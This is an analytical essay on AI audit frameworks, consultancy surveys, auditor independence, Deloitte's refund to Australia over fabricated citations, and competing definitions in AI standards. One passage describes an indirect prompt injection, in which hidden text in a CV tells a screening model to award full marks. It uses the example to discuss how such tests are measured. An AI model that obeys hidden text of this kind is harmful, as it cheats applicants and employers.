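McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rates organisations rather than AI systems. It scores each firm from one to four on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls over AI agents. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026.

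The accounting firms' lists look similar but often use the same word to mean different things, sometimes within one firm. EY's *Responsible AI means finding the balance between risk and reward* gives reliability two meanings: performing as expected and responding safely to new situations. KPMG's global text includes "societal well-being" in its definition of safety, but the firm's US page does not.

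| Word | Narrower meaning | Wider meaning | A case where the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistent performance within the intended scope (KPMG) | Also a safe response to new situations (EY) | An applicant sends a video instead of a CV |
| Security | No unauthorised access or corruption (EY) | Also protection from misinformation and adverse events (KPMG) | An applicant invents a degree |
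| Privacy | Compliance with privacy law (KPMG) | Data use limited to what the firm has stated, with a choice to opt out (Deloitte) | The vendor lawfully reuses CVs for a purpose it never announced |
| Safety | No harm to people, businesses or property (KPMG, US) | Also no harm to society (KPMG, global) | Fifty employers each turn away a few more people over fifty |

A contract that requires a "reliable and secure" tool "in line with leading frameworks" would therefore let the vendor choose the narrower meaning of each word.

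### Could an auditor use them?

The next table applies the five conditions for an auditable definition to one principle from each firm.

| Principle | Object | Property | Procedure | Pass condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte: keep and use data only as stated | Users' data | Use and storage time | None | The stated use and duration | None named |
| EY: reliability | AI systems | Precision and consistency | None | A "desired level" | None named |
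| KPMG: transparency | AI systems | Whether people learn that AI influenced a decision | None | "Reasonable" disclosure | None named |
| PwC: robustness | An AI system | Stability and performance | None | Performance requirements set elsewhere | None named |
| McKinsey: governance | The organisation | Maturity, from one to four | Answers to a survey | None | The answers |

Deloitte's privacy wording comes closest to a testable standard. If the vendor's notice promises to delete CVs after 12 months, an auditor can search its servers for older ones, and finding even one shows a breach. KPMG's transparency pillar is almost as testable. An auditor can check whether the application page tells people that software scores their CVs, though the vendor could argue that a sentence on page nine of the privacy notice is "reasonable". EY's reliability principle lets the company choose the acceptable error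 rate, so a tool that wrongly rejects 5% of applicants is reliable if 5% is the rate the company desired.

KPMG and EY present their principles mainly as rules for how their own people develop and use AI, and none of the firms wrote theirs as audit criteria. A one-page list can still help a board notice a subject it has neglected. A client that wants to audit against the principles needs its contract with the consultancy to specify the numbers they leave out. For example, the contract could replace "a desired level of precision" with "at most 0.5% wrong rejections a month, measured on 5,000 decisions".

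### What the surveys counted

Consultancies often support their advice with surveys of executives. The best known is EY's Responsible AI Pulse. In March and April 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in seven roles and 21 countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. A second round that summer also had 975 respondents. The press release from EY (2025) gives the dates of this round as both August and September and July and August, and the number of roles as both 11 and 10.

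In the second round, 99% of respondents reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY estimates the average loss at $4.4 million. Other surveys found far fewer companies with problems. About half of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 annual survey had seen a negative consequence, according to IDM's *McKinsey* report. EY also surveyed large US companies in 2026, and *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures.

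| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 senior executives | Financial losses from AI-related risks | 99% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Respondents to its annual survey | At least one negative consequence of AI use | 51% |
| EY, published September 2026 | 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
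| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | People responsible for AI governance or investment at about 500 organisations | AI-related incidents | About 8% |

Chance can't explain a range from 8% to 99%, because with 500 respondents the 95% margin of error on 8% is about two and a half points. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the surveys asked. EY's "risks" include failing to comply with AI regulations (57% of companies) and setbacks to sustainability goals (55%), which few people would call incidents. The employer in the example, which expects to pay £16,000 a month in claims, could truthfully report a loss to EY and no incident to McKinsey.

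Executives also can't report harm they haven't seen, such as wrong rejections that nobody noticed, so surveys of employees are a useful check. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it and presented AI-generated work as their own, and 66% said they had relied on its output without checking it. These answers are self-reported too, but people have little reason to invent something embarrassing.

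That also makes some of the executives' answers more believable than others. In EY's 2026 survey of US companies, 98% said they had a formal AI governance policy, and 26% admitted they couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. The admission is more informative, because having a policy is easy to report and makes a company look good. The true share may be higher than 26%, since some companies will wrongly believe they can detect such agents.

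### What the surveys can't show about controls

EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* calls responsible AI "a performance lever". Its evidence is that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. The 34% is a relative difference, so if 45% of companies without monitoring reported better growth, about 60% of those with it did. Monitoring may not explain these differences, because richer companies can afford more of it and executives who are enthusiastic about AI may give generous answers about both monitoring and results.

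EY also found that companies that lost more than $10 million had 4.5 of ten correct controls on average, while those that lost $1 million or less had 6.4. This result is harder to dismiss because company size alone would probably produce the opposite pattern. Bigger companies tend to have both more controls and larger losses. But an executive whose company has just lost $10 million may judge its controls more harshly than one whose company has been lucky.

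EY also asked the executives to match controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got all five right. Chief risk officers did slightly worse than average, at 11%. These scores are less bad than they sound, because someone who matched each risk correctly 65% of the time would get all five right about 12% of the time (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12), if the answers were independent. They are still a reason to be careful with the rest of the survey, which relies on the same executives to say which controls their companies have.

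McKinsey's 2026 survey collected answers from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, and weighted them by each country's share of world GDP. It reports which AI risks respondents' organisations "are working to mitigate". High performers were working on more risks than other organisations, especially unauthorised actions by AI and attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses. But the wording doesn't specify how much work counts, so it could include a company that has only planned to discuss a risk such as bias. Only 92 respondents were high performers, so a figure near 50% for that group has a margin of error of about ten points.

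The newest survey has the same difficulty. EY (2026) announced in December that organisations with connected controls over their AI agents were more likely to report greater savings. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery controls for most or all of their agents, so a finding about this group rests on about 105 organisations' own estimates of their savings.

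### Writing the framework, giving the advice and signing the opinion

The firms that publish these surveys also sell services to fix the problems the surveys find. PwC offers to find weaknesses in models and monitor their long-term performance, and Deloitte's Belgian office lists "Algorithm Assurance" among its services. EY's *Global Responsible AI Framework*, a case study on a UK government website, describes EY's review of a drug company's AI governance. EY calls the review an audit, but it also included advice, since the final report gave "suggested next steps" along with its findings.

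Suppose a firm publishes a framework, helps an employer design its monthly check of 500 decisions, and then gives an assurance opinion on whether the employer monitors its tool adequately. If errors double, the check catches the change in only 37% of months. By criticising the check, the firm would be criticising its own work, and it might lose the employer's consulting fees.

Independence rules cover part of this problem. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm can't sell a listed audit client a service if it might then have to audit its own work on the accounts. US law also bars auditors of listed companies from designing those companies' financial information systems. KPMG's framework accordingly ends with a note that some of its services may not be allowed for audit clients. But a CV tool has almost no effect on a company's accounts, so these rules would often let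 the auditor advise on it.

If a firm gives an assurance opinion on the tool itself, the ethics code requires it to identify threats to its independence and either reduce them to an acceptable level or decline the work. Using a separate team may be enough to reduce them, whereas a certification body may not certify a system it advised on. A "governance review" that ends in recommendations without an assurance opinion is ordinary consulting, so neither rule applies.

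None of these rules prevents a firm from assessing a client against a framework the firm wrote. But ISAE 3000, the standard for such opinions, requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion such as "a desired level of precision" would have trouble meeting these requirements unless the level were specified.

It is reasonable to let accounting firms both write frameworks and give advice, because few other organisations have enough people who understand both auditing and AI, and people who have built monitoring systems know where they fail. These reasons don't justify letting a firm attest to its own advice, since the client can hire a different firm for the opinion. The largest companies, however, have few firms to choose from. A bank that uses one of the big four as its auditor and the others as consultants may have no firm of that size left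 without a conflict. EY planned to separate its audit and consulting businesses, partly to escape such conflicts, but abandoned the split in 2023.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte delivered a "Statement of Assurance" in June 2025 and a final report in July.

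Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that some of the report's sources didn't exist and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list. It included two books that their supposed author confirmed she had never written, one of which the report cited on five pages. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

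The department had agreed that Deloitte could use particular AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and Deloitte acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff hadn't followed its internal policy on telling clients about its use of AI. The department complained that even when Deloitte apologised for the errors, it didn't mention AI as the cause.

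DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte says the errors didn't affect its findings. A review under its chief risk officer corrected the references and the case summary, and the firm stood by every recommendation. That may be right, since the work on the computer system was separate from the footnotes. But the journalist's list also included an error that was more than bad formatting. The report had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a design principle, although the article argued against the kind of system under review.

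One report isn't enough to establish how often Deloitte makes such mistakes, but it shows that a firm that sells advice on controls had a written control that didn't operate. A simple check would probably have caught the problem. If one reference in ten is false, a reviewer who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference.

### How audit firms check their own tools

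The FRC's review covered six firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. It examined how they approve and maintain the automated tools their auditors use to assess risks and gather evidence, for instance by searching all of a company's transactions for unusual ones. Only some of these tools used AI. The FRC calls the whole process "certification", although the firms do it themselves and no independent body issues a certificate.

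All six firms tested centrally approved tools before auditors used them. They did much less afterwards, mostly counting how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured whether the tools improved audits. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations when they approved it. One firm re-approved every tool at least every three years, while the others generally did so only after someone noticed a change. The firms acknowledged that AI brought risks their procedures might not cover, and were planning to update those procedures.

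These findings date from 2024, when the firms answered the FRC's questions, and the firms may have improved since. The FRC also didn't present its examples of good practice as requirements. Still, by the standard that banks and the AI Act apply to others, the firms tested their tools before release but largely failed to monitor the results.

In Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG UK's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, said the effect of AI on audit quality is "a subjective matter". She added that KPMG carefully monitors the adoption of its tools and aims for every auditor to use AI on every engagement. Tracking adoption is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on quality. For example, an employer that tracked only how many CVs its tool scored would not find out whether the tool had wrongly rejected candidates.

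Jefferis has a point that no single number captures the quality of an audit, which depends partly on judgement and on how hard the auditors press the client's managers. But a firm could measure part of it by planting 40 known errors in copies of old company ledgers, giving the copies to comparable teams with and without the tool, and counting the errors each team finds.

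## Whether firms and auditors can agree on common definitions

KPMG and EY define reliability differently, and the main standards give rival definitions of risk and of incident. An employer that receives audit reports on two recruitment tools may therefore be unable to tell which tool treats applicants better. The usual argument for common definitions runs like this:

1. Audit results are comparable only if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same finding.
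2. They will do so only if they share both terms and ways of measuring.
3. Today's documents supply neither.
4. So nobody can compare two firms' certificates or reports.

The conclusion is right about most reports on AI risk. But agreement between auditors isn't enough to make two firms comparable, and shared terms produce less agreement than the argument implies.

### When two auditors agree

Suppose two auditors review the same 100 controls. Each rates 80 of them effective, and they give the same rating to 84. That sounds good, but two people who handed out those ratings at random would still agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

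*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 16%, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, here 32%. Alpha is therefore 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, preferred values above 0.8 and treated 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

New York unintentionally ran a rough version of this test when state staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same bias audits where city staff had found one.

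If two vendors set their own limits on wrong rejections, competent auditors could all agree that both meet their limits, and an employer still wouldn't know which tool wrongly rejects fewer people.

Precise criteria make a finding repeatable, and a contract can set them without any international agreement, as the employer's clause about checking 500 decisions a month does. Common definitions become necessary only for comparing firms, because auditors then have to apply the same criteria to each one.

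### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors have already tried to compare companies on qualities about as hard to measure as fairness, using agencies' ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Alpha was 0.55, little better than for the two auditors above.

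To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate how much weight the agency gave each category. The estimated weights reproduced the real ratings well, so the researchers could split the disagreement into three parts. The right-hand column applies the same split to the recruitment tool.

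| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG | Two auditors of the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One reports a ratio of 0.93 for women at the median score, the other 0.75 at the cut-off |
| Scope | 38% | Only one agency considers lobbying | Only one tests for disability bias |
| Weight | 6% | Labour practices count for more at one agency | Errors make up half of one overall score and a quarter of the other |

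Most AI frameworks list topics to cover. Agreeing on such a list would resolve disagreements about scope, but auditors would still disagree about measurement, which was the largest source of disagreement in the ESG ratings.

These percentages may not apply to AI, and they depend on how the researchers defined their categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as disagreement about scope. But they got consistent results with another set of categories and with data from a later year.

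They also found a halo effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category was more likely to score it well in others, and this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An auditor who is impressed by a vendor's security records may likewise judge its bias tests too leniently.

Credit ratings agree so closely partly because they predict one fairly clear event, a failure to repay. ESG ratings have no such event to predict, and Berg (2025), in a later piece with the same title, expects them to keep diverging for that reason. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

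### Scoring software flaws with a shared formula

Unlike ESG raters, security analysts share a set of terms and a formula to combine them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws. An analyst sets eight metrics, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and the formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10, which is supposed to be the same whoever does the scoring.

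*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who disagreed about three of the metrics even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower, because each person scored four flaws. If each rating had an independent 25% chance of changing, 68% of people would change at least one (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). A small difference in score can also change the severity rating, since 6.9 is "medium" and 7.0 is "high".

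More training might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the metrics themselves than with the analysts' experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents, which 30% of the analysts had never read.

Although 85% of the users considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful. Even an inconsistent score can give a team with 500 flaws a rough order for fixing them. But scorers need to agree much more closely if a contract penalises a vendor for any flaw scoring 7.0 or more. The draft European standard on AI risk management defines severity without a formula, so auditors who use it will probably disagree at least as often as CVSS users do.

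### What counts as an AI system

ISO/IEC 22989, whose vocabulary other bodies borrow, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The EU AI Act's definition is narrower because it requires the system to infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. The Act's definition is also broader because it allows the objectives to be implicit.

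Suppose the employer uses five programs in hiring: the CV tool, a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and three filters its staff wrote by hand, one of which rejects anyone without a driving licence. All five arguably meet ISO's definition, but only the CV tool and the chatbot meet the Act's. If the employer has tested only those two, it can report testing 100% of its AI systems by the Act's definition or 40% by ISO's.

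The US government changed its term for AI but kept the definition. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". SI covers whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defined as AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and other documents keep their wording until someone amends them, so a 2025 contract that cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 still refers to the same document.

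The definition may change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models at or near superintelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Some federal agencies use both terms. The Department of Energy, for instance, announced awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

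Technology companies and many legislators also use "superintelligence" for something much more powerful. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The recruitment tool counts as SI in a federal document but falls far short of the bill's definition. A supplier code that forbade "super intelligence" could be read under either definition.

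A new name causes auditors less trouble than a new definition would, since they can read "SI" as "AI". Wiley warns that federal wording may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. A contract can avoid most of the problem by citing a definition by its section number instead of relying on the term.

### Vocabularies, zero drafts and overviews

Firms and auditors can agree on what a word means without agreeing on how to measure the thing it names. ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. If a screening tool passes 18% of women and 24% of men month after month, an auditor can call the difference bias under this definition. The definition doesn't set a threshold, so a steady gap of a tenth of a percentage point is bias too. It is also deliberately neutral, so a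 tool that treats qualified applicants better than unqualified ones is biased in this sense. A contract requiring a tool "free of bias as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would therefore prohibit the screening the tool is meant to do.

NIST hopes to speed up agreement with "zero drafts", texts that it writes with public comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The proposed standard on AI testing is one of them. The early stage is much more open than usual because people can comment without joining a committee or travelling to its meetings. But the later votes aren't open in this way, and the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI can rewrite the drafts it receives. Other countries may also resist a draft from one government, though the first complete text usually has an advantage.

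Terms for attacks on AI systems are more developed. NIST published a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), and later replaced it. NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, focuses on AI agents. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index lets other documents refer to a specific kind of attack. The draft's sentence about its glossary is nearly identical to one in an earlier NIST edition, but has "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

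Earlier editions used "indirect prompt injection" for attacks like the hidden text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks. Two testers who use this term will know they are discussing the same attack, but they can still report very different results, because a taxonomy doesn't determine how many attempts a test should include. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, a tester who makes a single attempt has a 2% chance of success, while one who makes 25 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

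CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a draft technical report (TR 18347) for providers of high-risk systems, explains how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act, and what their key terms mean. It contains no requirements or guidance and will give no presumption of conformity, so an auditor couldn't fail the recruitment vendor for using a word differently. It could still help the vendor avoid buying the wrong standard or confusing two definitions.

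### One row of NIST's mapping

Some firms say they don't need common definitions because mappings already connect the frameworks. NIST, for example, has published a table that matches the subcategories of its framework with parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

Under Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates its AI system for safety risks. It also demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. NIST maps this subcategory to four items in ISO/IEC 42001: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and clause 8.2 on risk assessment.

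Suppose the employer treats wrong rejections as a safety risk and tolerates at most 40 a month, but the tool makes 80. The employer keeps logs, monitors the tool every month, has tested it against documented criteria, and has repeated its risk assessment, so it can produce evidence for all four ISO items. But it hasn't achieved Measure 2.6, because the tool exceeds the employer's limit. The ISO items and Measure 2.6 are therefore not equivalent, since an employer can meet the ISO items without achieving Measure 2.6.

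The row also leaves out the closest matches in ISO/IEC 42001, which are clause 6.1.3 on accepting residual risk and clause 8.3 on verifying that the treatment works.

The row on fairness has a similar gap. NIST pairs its subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias with ISO items on assessing the system's impact on individuals, groups and society. An employer could write a thoughtful assessment of how the system's treatment of career gaps might affect women without calculating any pass rates. NIST lists the item on individuals and groups beside at least 15 subcategories, so a firm that treated the mapped items as equivalent could use one impact assessment to claim it had achieved 15 outcomes.

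The table also seems to contain some copying errors. Item B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another. But the table is a good index. A firm that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can use it to find documents that may help with NIST's framework, and then check each one against NIST's wording.

### Certificates and materiality

Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with the same scope are comparable as evidence of a working management system, but the audit isn't meant to rank firms by how many applicants they wrongly reject. Buyers who use certificates to choose between tools, for instance by awarding ten points for a certificate on a procurement form, need test results as well.

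Another objection is that AI auditors shouldn't need perfect definitions, because financial audit works well enough without them. The central term in financial audit, materiality, depends on judgement. Under international accounting rules, information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Auditors turn this definition into a numerical threshold, and they don't all choose the same one. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £20 million, an auditor who uses 5% of profit sets the threshold at £1 million, and a stricter one who uses 3% sets it at £600,000. An error of £800,000 is material only to the stricter auditor.

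The two financial auditors disagree only about whether the £800,000 error matters. They agree on its size because both count in pounds and apply the same rules about what a company may record as revenue. Two auditors of the recruitment tool can disagree about the measurement itself, as with the ratios of 0.93 and 0.75. British auditors of listed companies also have to publish the materiality threshold they used, so readers can see the judgement and allow for it. AI auditors could start publishing their thresholds now, but agreeing on what to measure and how will take longer.

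### Who writes the definitions, and who can read them

A company on a standards committee has a reason to prefer definitions that suit its existing records. Suppose a committee had to define "wrong rejection". If it counts every rejected applicant whom experienced recruiters would have passed, the recruitment tool makes 80 wrong rejections a month. If it counts only those whom the employer would eventually have hired, and the employer hires one in 20 of those who pass, the tool makes about four. Both definitions are defensible, but a vendor would much prefer the second.

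In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported on the membership of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. It found that just over half of the members worked for companies or consultancies and about one in ten came from civil society groups. In the United States, NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National (2026). NIST has since renamed it and given it six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

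Companies belong on these committees because they have the systems, the data and most of the people who have tried to measure these things, and because a definition that no firm could apply would help nobody. The imbalance matters most for choices such as 80 or four, where having someone to speak for applicants is more important than engineering knowledge.

People outside the committees may also have to pay to read the standards. NIST's documents are free, but ISO usually charges between 100 and 250 Swiss francs for a standard. A small vendor that wanted five, covering management systems, risk, impact assessment, testing and logging, could spend about 1,000 francs. That is little compared with the cost of an audit, but it is a lot for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the auditor should have checked. ISO's browsing platform shows definitions for free, such as the meaning of "AI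 system", but not the requirements firms have to meet.

Standards bodies defend charging for standards on the grounds that sales help fund their work and make them less dependent on governments and large members. That defence is weaker for standards with legal effects. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning probably applies to EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI providers, although requesting the standard would be less convenient than downloading it.

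### Agree now, or wait?

Some people want common definitions as soon as possible. The AI Act's duties for recruitment tools begin in December 2027 and Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in January 2028, whether or not anyone has agreed on terms. Meanwhile, firms with their own definitions are collecting records that they can't pool. The history of CVSS supports this view. Its maintainers published a first version in 2005, have revised it several times, and have kept most users' goodwill despite its faults.

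Others would wait until measurement improves. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it "would set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. The four-fifths rule shows that an imperfect measure can persist for decades, since US agencies have kept it despite its erratic results for small groups. The case for waiting is also strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, where methods change with every generation of models, and for monitoring, where NIST found in 2026 that common terminology was only beginning to form.

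Working sector by sector avoids the need for one definition that suits both CV screening and power grids. Recruiters could agree among themselves on what counts as a wrong rejection. But the developer of the underlying language model may have to report errors in different ways for employers, banks and hospitals. A firm that sells one product in two sectors would have the same problem.

The least ambitious proposal is to standardise only how firms report. For ESG, Berg favours standard disclosures by companies but thinks regulating how raters interpret them could hinder innovation. A recruitment vendor could publish, for each group, how many people applied, how many scored above the median and how many cleared the cut-off. Any reader could then calculate the ratio of 0.75 at the cut-off, even if the vendor advertises the 0.93. A common format still needs a few common definitions, such as whether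 someone who applies twice counts once or twice. It also works poorly for wrong rejections, because each vendor's recruiters may judge the CVs differently.

These proposals conflict less than their supporters tend to assume, because each suits different terms. Firms could start reporting counts in a common format now. The recruitment sector should define wrong rejection, and a common measure of catastrophic risk will probably have to wait.

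Before putting a definition into a standard, a committee could also test whether auditors agree when they apply it. Laboratories routinely run this kind of test by sending the same sample to many testers. Twenty auditors could each judge the same 100 rejected CVs, which would cost £2,500 at three minutes a CV and £25 an hour. If their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.667, the committee would know that its definition wasn't ready, and it could use the CVs on which the auditors disagreed to work out which words to change.
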